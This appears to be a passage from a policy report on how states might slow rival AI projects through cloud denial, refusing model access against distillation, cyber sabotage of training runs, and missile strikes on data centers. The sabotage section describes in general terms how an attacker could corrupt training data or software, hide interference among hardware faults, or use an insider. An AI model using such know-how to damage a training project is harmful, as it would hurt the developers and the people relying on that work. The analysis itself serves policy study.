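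A customer that is cut off can no longer use the provider's chips, but it may still have its work. A model with a trillion weights, plus the extra data needed to resume training, takes up perhaps 15 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in under four hours, so a careful customer will keep recent checkpoints somewhere the provider can't reach. A customer that stored everything with the provider could lose months of training.

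A government that cuts off a cloud customer will find the measure works best the first time. Afterward, other customers who can afford it will buy their own chips or move to a provider that government cannot command. China's commerce ministry has also threatened countermeasures if the United States acts alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

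Denying cloud access also favors the country whose companies provide the cloud services. The leading American laboratories rely on American companies and on data centers in the United States, so China cannot cut off their access.

### Refusing access to the models

A developer can use a rival's model to write software and do research, or to produce training data for a model of its own. Refusing access is meant to prevent both. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

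Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's output. AsiaOne describes a typical case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which learned to imitate the answers without anyone having to steal o1's weights. Developers everywhere use the technique, often on their own models, to make smaller and cheaper versions.

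Anthropic's experience suggests that closing accounts does not keep determined customers out for long. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 700 per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns from shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of near-identical requests. The companies had bought access through resellers, who replaced each closed account with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

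### The advisory and the Chinese reply

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 8, 2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They called this distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. They also said MiniMax had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development.

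The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts and share what they learn. They also recommended "subtly" altering the answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. This comes close to covert sabotage of a training run, although the company would be changing only its own product. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why.

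China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, said that American companies distill Chinese models too, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July, where AsiaOne reports they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

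The ministry is right that the technique is common and legal. That does not excuse opening accounts under false identities, which is a large part of what Anthropic and the agencies allege.

### How much does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

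Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, tried to judge the effect from Anthropic's figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of the main datasets used to train Olmo 3 after its initial training on text. But DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert thinks would have had a negligible effect on its next model. These figures cover only the traffic that one American company detected, so the true totals could be much higher.

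Volume is also a poor measure of benefit. Lambert notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student worse. In a later article, *How distillation is used today*, he argues that distillation is becoming less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks. The student must do that practice itself, which takes chips. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that ending distillation would not massively hamper Chinese laboratories.

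Some of the advisory's details are unreliable. It says Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes any effect on that model unlikely. It also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although both came out months after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to the DeepSeek models. These problems don't show that the campaigns never happened, but they weaken the claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work.

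Anthropic argues that much of China's progress came from American models, and that people have misread this progress as evidence that chip controls don't work. It adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but its point about chips agrees with Lambert's. The evidence so far suggests that distillation is a useful shortcut, especially for a laboratory entering a new area, but not the main explanation for China's position. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the unrelated newsletter Interconnected, predicts that a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback, felt most by independent laboratories that lack the large technology companies' data.

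As long as a model is on sale to millions of people, banning some customers can only make distillation slower and more expensive. A laboratory could prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it private, but it would give up the revenue from selling it. Refusing access is pointless for models with open weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some unreleased weights, and the November rule removed that control as well.

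### Three projects

Suppose a Chinese startup owns no H100s and rents 20,000 from one operator in Malaysia. If the operator closes the account, the startup's training run stops that day. It can resume from a checkpoint only if another provider rents the startup enough chips, and Chinese providers are short of good ones. If every suitable provider refuses, and the startup's investors leave before it finds a way around the refusals, the measure halts the project. The startup could still stay below the threshold by renting a few hundred chips and build a smaller model, perhaps with distilled data.

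A large Chinese technology company with a subsidiary in Singapore is harder to stop. The November rule covers the subsidiary because of its parent, so moving the contract to Singapore would not avoid it. The company could instead work through a firm that looks independent, and a provider might not discover the firm's real owners. Even if the provider did, the parent could move its most important training to its data centers in China and give up some of its other work. Denial would delay and weaken its frontier project, by an amount that depends on how much of its compute was abroad.

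No cloud provider can cut off a state program that owns its data centers. If the program needs more compute, the government can order domestic cloud companies to provide it, leaving less for their ordinary customers. Such a program may still want American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Closing the researchers' accounts might deprive the program of some useful data, but it would keep the answers it had already collected and could still use its own chips.

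## Cyber sabotage of training runs

A state program that owns its chips and data centers can keep working without any supplier's permission, but a rival can still try to interfere with its software. Cyber sabotage is the use of code to deliberately damage a project or make it work badly, whether hackers send the code from abroad or an employee installs it.

The MAIM ladder separates covert degradation, which makes a project underperform until somebody notices the problem and finds the cause, from open disruption, which shuts the project down until the damage is repaired.

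### What an attacker could interfere with

Published strategy papers describe the targets only in general terms. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the training data, since a model trained on corrupted examples learns the wrong things, and the training process, including the weights and the updates made to them at each step. An attacker could instead make the hardware less reliable by interfering with the software that handles faulty chips or, much earlier, by tampering with production at the factory.

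Power and cooling are the obvious targets for open disruption, because chips stop at once if they overheat or lose electricity. Chips that shut down safely can restart the same day, but if the attack ruins a large piece of equipment, the project may wait months for a replacement.

Tampering with data or training software usually requires access to the developer's own systems. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an intelligence agency could gain that access through hackers or an employee it had recruited or blackmailed. Cooling and power may be easier to reach, since a landlord or utility often runs them.

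### How interference can hide

The main argument that covert sabotage would work is that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage. A laboratory that trains a mediocre model may blame its own design choices, and it has no undamaged copy for comparison.

Hardware faults offer similar cover, but sustained sabotage is easier to detect. Suppose a run uses 20,000 chips and each chip fails once in five years on average. Engineers will see about 11 failures a day. If an attacker causes three more, the total of 14 will not look unusual, because about one normal day in five has at least that many. Over a month, however, the total rises from about 330 to about 420, and chance alone would rarely move it by more than 40. Engineers who know the normal failure rate would notice the increase, but those using a new generation of chips might not know that rate yet.

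Security at AI companies has also been weak. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called it "remarkably lax" at most laboratories. They were defending a strategy that depends on sabotage being feasible, but some of their critics also consider security weak. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A laboratory that can't prevent theft might still catch sabotage, because a saboteur has to change something without anyone noticing, while a thief only has to read files.

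### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented sabotage of AI training was by an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed the intern, Peking University student Tian Keyu, for interfering with colleagues' training runs. Fortune (2024) reported social media posts that put the damage at up to $10 million. ByteDance said rumors that it had lost such sums and that more than 8,000 chips were affected were seriously exaggerated, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The company said the interference had affected a research project but no official projects, TechNode (2024) reported.

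ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to Insurance Journal (2024). The court awarded it 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

Accounts differ widely on how long the interference lasted. Tian admits that he stopped another intern's programs, but says he did it by hand about five times in roughly ten days, because he objected to how that intern treated the rest of the group. ByteDance's internal notice, which 凤凰网 quoted in July 2026, dates the attacks to June and July 2024. People who worked on the affected projects have circulated a document alleging that two projects were disrupted for four months. Three of them vouch for it by name, and 凤凰网 found that two of the three were joint lead authors on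 the larger project.

According to the document, looking for the fault accounted for most of the cost. When a few machines misbehaved, the engineers couldn't tell whether the hardware, the data, the settings or the code was to blame. They reran jobs and tried to reproduce the problem on other machines, and when a run recovered they still didn't know whether they had fixed anything. The document alleges that Tian took part in discussions of the problem. On July 30 a colleague happened to notice that somebody had altered code on one machine, and the next day the team found files they believe Tian had used.

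Tian already had access that a foreign agency would first have to obtain, so the case is better evidence about insiders than about hackers. The first of the two projects used at most about 100 chips. Far more people watch a frontier run, but a fault could also go unnoticed in far more places.

### Stuxnet and fast16

The best-known case of sabotage by states is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel created to damage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that a Dutch mole installed it in Iran in the fall of 2007. The malware raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and made them spin out of control, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It went undetected for three years, until it spread to computers outside the plant and made them crash.

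MIRI uses Stuxnet to illustrate the limits of sabotage, saying the malware probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. But according to Zero Day, the attackers wanted gradual losses that Iran's engineers could not explain, to slow the program and gain time for negotiations. So the 11% figure is a poor guide to how much damage such malware could do if its makers didn't mind it being discovered.

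A closer precedent for sabotaging AI training is fast16, malware from about 2005 that falsified the results of calculations instead of damaging machines. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne described it in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the malware targeted two engineering programs, and only when they were simulating the kind of explosion that sets off a nuclear weapon. The physicist David Albright told Zero Day that the evidence points to Iran's weapons program as the target, though he could not exclude other countries such as North Korea.

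Engineers on an infected network would have seen false pressure readings, which could make a sound design look like a failure. Switching computers would not have helped, because the malware spread through the network and produced the same errors everywhere. Its makers adapted it to as many as ten versions of the software. They seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers went back to the old version when the results looked odd, and that the attackers followed them. Nobody outside the program knows how much time it lost, or whether its engineers ever found the malware.

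AI developers have one advantage over those engineers. They can test the actual model on new problems at any stage, whereas a weapons program that has stopped physical tests has little except simulations to judge its designs by. An attacker could falsify one set of scores, but would have more trouble hiding a weak model from the hundreds of people who use it every day.

### Why sabotage may only cause delay

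MIRI thinks sabotage would slow an AI project but not stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could well notice interference long before the run ended. They could then resume from a checkpoint saved before the damage.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint works only if the developers also remove the cause of the trouble. A checkpoint restores the model's weights, but if someone has altered the data or the training software, the resumed run will go wrong again. The developers also have to know when the trouble began, so that they can choose a checkpoint from before the damage without throwing away more good work than necessary.

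Suppose attacks succeed every P days and each one costs the project L days, counting discarded work, the search for the cause and the repairs. Then

speed as a share of normal = (P − L) ÷ P.

With a successful attack every 30 days, a run that would normally take 100 days would go as follows:

| Days lost per attack | Speed | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 103 days |
| 6 | 80% | 125 days |
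| 15 | 50% | 200 days |
| 27 | 10% | 1,000 days |
| 30 | 0% | Never |

Progress stops only when L reaches P, at which point the project loses work as fast as it completes it. The delay grows faster as L approaches P. Raising L from one day to 15 adds about 97 days to the run, while raising it from 15 to 27 adds another 800. An attacker who can't cause losses close to those at the bottom of the table will impose at most a moderate delay.

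An open attack that only deletes files would delay a well-prepared project by perhaps a day while it restores its backups, so the attacker would have to succeed every day to halt training. If the attack instead destroys cooling equipment that takes 90 days to replace, one success every 90 days is enough, provided the project has nowhere else to train.

Covert attacks can waste more training time because the damage builds up unnoticed. If developers notice a problem after 20 days and need five more to trace it, they may lose 25 days. But severe interference shows up quickly in the model's performance, so the attacker has to keep it mild to avoid detection, and then it may not do much harm.

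P and L both change over time. Developers who discover an attack will close the flaw that let the attacker in, so the next successful attack may take longer. But discovery can also increase the time lost to every later fault. Zero Day reports that Stuxnet kept harming Iran's program after its exposure because engineers no longer trusted their equipment. A laboratory that has found one saboteur may spend a week checking whether an ordinary bug is sabotage.

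Using malware to shut down all of a country's AI computing would be harder still. MIRI notes that the country's data centers may use different hardware and belong to different organizations, and that those organizations could stop malware from spreading simply by turning off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add that a project could move its training to another site.

MIRI also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out an AI race. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. Even unrestricted cyberattacks did not halt development in any game the essay's author had seen. The author concedes that the sample is small, and the results depend heavily on what the game's designers assume about sabotage.

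Slowing the rival may be enough for a government that fears domination. If sabotage slows the leader to 80% of normal speed and the follower works at full speed, the follower gains one day in every five and closes a 90-day lead in 450 days. If both sides sabotage each other equally, the leader stays ahead by the same amount of progress. A government that fears losing control of AI gains some time in either case, though less than it might from an agreed pause requiring the same sacrifice.

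### AI in attack and defense

AI models can now find flaws in software and work out what unfamiliar code does, which helps both saboteurs and defenders. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found a sample of fast16 in 2019 and tried for years to decipher it. According to Zero Day, he and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk succeeded only after they turned to AI. If a laboratory can examine suspicious code in days instead of years, a saboteur can't rely for long on the code being hard to understand.

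AI also helps attackers. Building Fast16 required people who understood both nuclear weapons physics and how particular programs worked, a combination that Symantec's Vikram Thakur said would be unusual in any era. AI can supply some of that expertise to states that lack it. It can also search a target's software for vulnerabilities far faster than a human team.

In the arithmetic above, faster flaw-finding makes attacks more frequent, which lowers P, and faster diagnosis lowers L. If both fall by half, the project's speed stays the same, because only their ratio matters. It isn't clear which has fallen further in 2026. The leading laboratories can search their own code with models that outsiders don't have, and can repair it as soon as they find a flaw. They have less control over chip firmware and cooling systems, which they may have to wait for a supplier to fix. AI also now writes most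 of their code, and no human has closely read much of it.

None of this helps much against an insider with permission to change the code. A laboratory can reduce that risk by requiring a second person to approve changes and by keeping logs that no single employee can edit. These precautions also slow down honest researchers, so the threat of sabotage can delay the project even if no attack occurs.

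### Secrecy and warning

A state that sabotages a rival in secret avoids a public crisis. The victim's leaders are under no pressure to retaliate, perhaps with heavier force, because they don't know they were attacked. But they also receive no warning, so they may rebuild the project exactly as before.

Even when developers find the sabotage, they may not know who did it. Wildeford and Delaney count this as one of the main differences from nuclear deterrence, in which a country has to know who attacked it to strike back. They expect AI to make the problem worse by imitating the coding style of other countries' hackers. A third country could then sabotage an American laboratory and leave evidence pointing to China.

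Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage deters even when nobody can name the culprit. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas a state following their strategy would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded. To be deterred, the project's backers need to believe only that somebody will ruin it, without knowing who. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat is costly even if nobody carries it out, because a project that goes ahead must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

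Their reply is convincing for a project that has not started, but weaker once sabotage has begun, when they want to use early attacks to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. If an anonymous attack hits a laboratory that is training a new model, automating its research and selling a chatbot, its leaders can't tell from the attack which of these to stop. They also can't know whether stopping would end the attacks, so they have less reason to comply.

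The attacking government could solve much of this by privately telling the other government which activities it would disrupt, or by admitting to an attack afterward while denying it in public. Both governments could then avoid a public confrontation. But the victim would know whom to blame. To be believed, the attacker might also have to reveal how it got in, which would help the victim keep it out.

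## Physical attacks on data centers, power and chip plants

A missile strike is much harder to disown than a cyberattack, whose victim may never learn who did it. What a missile destroys also takes longer to replace than software. Writers on AI had been discussing such strikes on large data centers for three years before there was any real experience of them, in March 2026.

### From a worldwide ban to the MAIM ladder

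In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed airstrikes to enforce an international ban on large AI training runs. His TIME magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for every country to stop these runs and close its large clusters of AI chips, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Members of the agreement would track every chip sold and keep lowering the limit on training compute as algorithms improved. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, they should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky considered human extinction the alternative, and wrote that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. The proposal is dangerous, and it is also legally doubtful because the country attacked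 would not have joined the ban.

Hendrycks and colleagues place physical attacks above cyber sabotage on their MAIM ladder. They mostly describe such attacks as something frightened leaders may resort to if milder measures fail. They also want rivals to share enough information that nobody bombs a data center that only serves consumers.

The two proposals would justify an attack on different grounds. Yudkowsky would treat any large cluster as a violation, whatever its owner does with it. Satellites can often find large clusters, so members of the agreement could enforce his rule without knowing what the chips were doing. But the rule would also cover many harmless sites, and a government could not honestly invoke it while running large clusters of its own. MAIM would let both sides keep developing AI as long as neither made a bid for dominance, so an attacker would have to know what the rival's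 chips were doing, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to learn.

Some defense analysts have since discussed strikes for a third purpose, keeping a rival from winning the AI race. According to an automated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a CNAS report suggested strikes to stop China from being first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This is weak evidence of what CNAS advised, because an automated summary can easily describe an option as recommended when the report only examined it.

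### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers. The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran in late February, and Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American bases. Drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly, and another exploded near the third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which researches and certifies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider.

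AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones" with separate buildings, power, cooling and network connections. A region is supposed to survive the loss of one zone. The UAE region lost two of its three zones at once, and the Bahrain region lost one when its power failed. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off electricity, and water from the fire suppression systems ruined more equipment. Several large UAE banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem reported disruptions. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure of the backup arrangements to simultaneous damage at several sites. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the zones of an AWS region are all within 100 kilometers of each other. They are far enough apart for the region to survive a fire or a local power cut, but an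 attacker who can reach one zone can probably reach them all.

Recovery was slow and incomplete. Two days after the strikes, AWS reported progress in the UAE, but at the end of April it still expected repairs there to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On September 15, it announced that it could not recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. By mid-September, most customers had restored their services in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still access.

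Iran had meanwhile attacked again in April, a day after its Revolutionary Guards threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. A second zone in Amazon's Bahrain cloud region failed that month, taking the whole region offline. ICT Business, citing the conflict monitor ACLED, reports that projectiles hit a site at Askar on July 18 and 21 and another at Zallaq on July 24. European satellite images show damage in both towns. The Guards said they had used cruise missiles and had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain. But the region was already offline, and Amazon's status page showed no new effect, according to BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure*.

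Iran said it attacked because of the war. Its Fars news agency said the first Bahrain strike was meant to find out how such centers support the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks. Iranian state media presented the July attack as retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*). It isn't known whether any of the strikes hindered American operations. An Air Force contractor said the military keeps its more sensitive cloud work in the United States, so the strikes may have missed the military work Iran said it was targeting.

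### What the strikes did and did not test

The strikes showed that a large data center is easy to put out of action; in Bahrain, a near miss was enough. Guards and fences keep out intruders but not drones, and much of the equipment a data center needs is outside the server halls. A fairly small attack can therefore stop a site without destroying most of its computers.

Threats also affected sites that nobody had hit. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE, but more than a year after the announcement it had not signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may not be the only reason, but a company choosing where to put tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips has good cause to avoid a country where cruise missiles are landing on data centers.

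The strikes are much weaker evidence about whether bombing could stop a frontier project. Iran was not trying to stop one, and no report places a frontier training run at any of the sites. The Gulf is also within easy reach of Iranian drones, while the largest American AI data centers are on the other side of the world. Amazon could afford to lose a few Gulf data centers, since it planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

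A frontier project might find it harder to move than Amazon's customers did. A bank's software can run on a few ordinary servers almost anywhere, but a training run may need 50,000 advanced chips with fast connections between them, and few places have that many to spare. But the project could cheaply protect its past work by keeping checkpoints on another continent. The customers who permanently lost data in the Gulf had kept it in only one place.

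### Four kinds of target

An attacker could strike the data centers, their electricity supply, the factories that make their chips, or the companies that make the machines those factories use. The table gives rough judgments of what each attack would involve.

| Target | Number to hit | Time to rebuild | Harm to others | Effect on chips already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | A few for one project, perhaps hundreds for a country | Months to a few years | Staff, neighbors and other customers | Destroys or stops them |
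| Power supply | At least one plant or connection per site | Days for a simple repair, months or more for large equipment | Homes and hospitals on the same grid | Stops them until power returns |
| Advanced chip factories | A few clusters, mostly in Taiwan | Years | Every industry that uses advanced chips | None |
| Lithography suppliers | One leading company and its main suppliers | Probably many years | The whole chip industry | None |

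Chip plants are the fewest of these targets and the slowest to rebuild, but attacks on them also take the longest to affect a project. Suppose an attack stopped a rival from getting any new chips for a year. If its stock of compute would otherwise have doubled every nine months, it would end the year with about 40% of the compute it had expected. That is a serious loss, but the rival could go on training with the chips it already had. If the danger was an intelligence recursion a few months away, the attack would take effect too late to prevent it.

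The main chip factories are also more useful targets for China than for the United States. Taiwan's factories make Nvidia's chips, so destroying them would hurt American developers most, and it would make no sense for the United States to bomb them to hold back China. Its equivalent target would be SMIC's factories on the Chinese mainland. China would also lose less than the United States if ASML stopped production, because it already cannot buy the company's most advanced chipmaking machines, but an attack on ASML in the Netherlands, a NATO member, could bring the whole alliance into the conflict.

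Attacks on the power supply have the least predictable results. An attack on a shared grid could black out a city while the data center keeps running on its own generators. Some AI sites now have their own power plants, and an attack on one of those could stop the site without cutting off power to anyone else.

MIRI suggests moving the red line back to advanced chip production, or to the gathering of chips in large data centers. Both are easier to see than a dangerous training run, and a threat made that early would leave more time for negotiation. But MIRI acknowledges that an earlier red line would also hold back ordinary uses of AI. A government would also have to be willing to attack a rival over a factory whose chips might be used in hospital scanners.

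### Can anyone protect a large site?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a frontier project cannot protect itself from a determined attacker. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. They estimate that building a data center underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling so many chips underground is difficult, and expanding the site later would be harder still. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

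The delay matters because AI sites grow so quickly. If an ordinary data center takes a year to build, an underground one would take three to five years and open two to four years later. The record for computing capacity at one site has recently doubled every seven months, and at that pace it would grow about elevenfold in two years. An underground site planned to match the record at the time could therefore open with a small fraction of the capacity its rivals had above ground. The builders could partly close this gap by installing the newest chips at the end, but they could not easily add more power and cooling.

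By contrast, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is how Mazarr restates their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. MIRI similarly doubts that hypersonic missiles, drones or even weapons in space could cover enough sites. The MIRI author also had not seen physical strikes halt AI development in a tabletop exercise.

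These arguments are partly about different tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind one huge site, which an attacker needs to hit once, while the RAND argument is about a whole country's AI industry. The number of targets an attacker would face depends on how concentrated the compute is.

No single site holds much of America's compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, seven times as many as China. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million. If the American total has since doubled every nine months, it is now over 30 million, and Colossus 2 has between 3% and 4% of it. Even if every American site were that large, an attacker would have to destroy more than 25 of them to remove 90% of the country's AI compute. Most are much smaller, so the RAND paper's figure of "hundreds" is plausible. China's compute is also spread out.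 Huawei's site at Horinger has only about 4% as much compute as all of China had a year ago.

A single project's compute is much more concentrated. A leading laboratory may do most of its largest training runs at a handful of sites, and Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the new "megacampuses" to become high-value targets. A few dozen conventional missiles might interrupt that laboratory's work, and might end the project if the laboratory were a private company without government support. But a government that considered the project vital could take over chips from cloud companies and other laboratories, and the attacker would then face the hundreds of targets described in the RAND analysis. How much time the attacker gained would depend on how quickly the government could do this.

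The distance to targets matters as well as their number. American bombers and submarines can bring conventional weapons within range of most of China, while China has some ways to reach the middle of the United States, but fewer. Kim and Colby (2023), in *No Sanctuary*, warn that even a small Chinese strike on the American homeland could be devastating if it hit the right targets. They focus mainly on America's ability to fight a war, which may depend on fewer sites than its AI industry does. Their warning makes a Chinese strike on one AI project more plausible, but it doesn't show that China could disable all of them.

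### Should states harden their data centers?

Owners of large, vulnerable sites can try to make them less vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, defend them against missiles and hackers, and keep spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry. The idea is that a rival will not start a war to destroy something it knows will survive.

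Hendrycks and colleagues fear that hardening data centers would invite attack. A rival that saw a huge underground data center being built might conclude that its owner was preparing a bid for dominance, and attack before the site was finished. They think even rumors of such a project could cause alarm. They want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit defenses against ballistic missiles.

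Both sides appeal to the Cold War. Hardened missile silos made war less likely because they guaranteed that each superpower could retaliate, while missile defenses threatened that guarantee. A hardened data center is like a silo if AI gives its owner only gradual advantages, as Mazarr expects, because the owner is then protecting part of its economy. It is more like a missile defense if it might produce a decisive weapon, because it could then let its owner escape retaliation.

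The Iranian strikes have made an agreement against hardening data centers more difficult. The UAE is considering building data centers underground, and Chris McGuire, a technology official in the Biden administration, has said that data centers in the Middle East may need missile defenses. These are ordinary precautions for a country within range of Iranian drones, but an observer could not easily distinguish them from preparations to shield a superintelligence project. Governments will also be reluctant to promise to leave their data centers exposed. An agreement might work better if it allowed protection against drones and restricted only very large construction deep underground.

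### Building away from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend putting large AI data centers in remote places, so that bombing one would kill fewer civilians. During the Cold War, the superpowers put many missile silos far from major cities for the same reason.

Some developers already build on cheap land away from cities for commercial reasons. Training runs do not have to be near a model's users, because a short delay in sending the finished model doesn't matter. But much other computing is in populated areas. Three counties in Northern Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters, have more than 300 data centers, according to Balents. If a frontier project lost a remote site and moved its work there, a rival could attack it again only by striking the suburbs of Washington.

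One objection to remote siting is that it makes a strike easier to contemplate. A president who would never bomb a suburb might approve a night attack on an isolated data center. Supporters of MAIM could welcome this because it makes the threat more credible, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks the first strike could lead to a much larger war.

How serious a strike would be depends more on whether it starts a war than on how many people are near the site. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike would kill 500 people at an urban site and 50 at a remote one, and that either strike had a 5% chance of starting a war that killed a million. The risk of war would add 50,000 expected deaths in both cases. Moving the facility from the urban site to the remote one would therefore reduce expected deaths only if it made a strike no more than about 1% likelier. But fewer deaths at the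 site would also put less pressure on the attacked country's leaders to retaliate. If that reduced the chance of war from 5% to 4%, the move would reduce expected deaths unless it made a strike more than about 26% likelier.

A determined project might instead put its chips in a city, using the residents as protection. Its government would have to expose its own people to an attack, and it might believe that no rival would attack under those conditions. A government that promised to build only in remote places, and kept the promise, would give up that protection and so give its rivals some evidence that it was not planning a bid for dominance.

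## Prevention, pre-emption and the law on using force

A government that attacks a rival's AI project before the project has harmed anyone will probably call the attack self-defense. Pre-emption means striking first when an enemy is about to attack, for example by bombing missiles that are being fueled for launch. Prevention means striking to stop a threat that may develop later, for example by bombing a factory that could one day make missiles. Many lawyers accept a narrow right of pre-emption, but few think a state may use force preventively on its own authority.

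### Which one describes an attack on an unfinished AI project?

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, except when the UN Security Council authorizes it or in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, the victim has to wait for the attack. Lawyers who would let a state act slightly sooner usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that supplied rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the boat in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defense that was, as quoted by Fair Observer, "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation".

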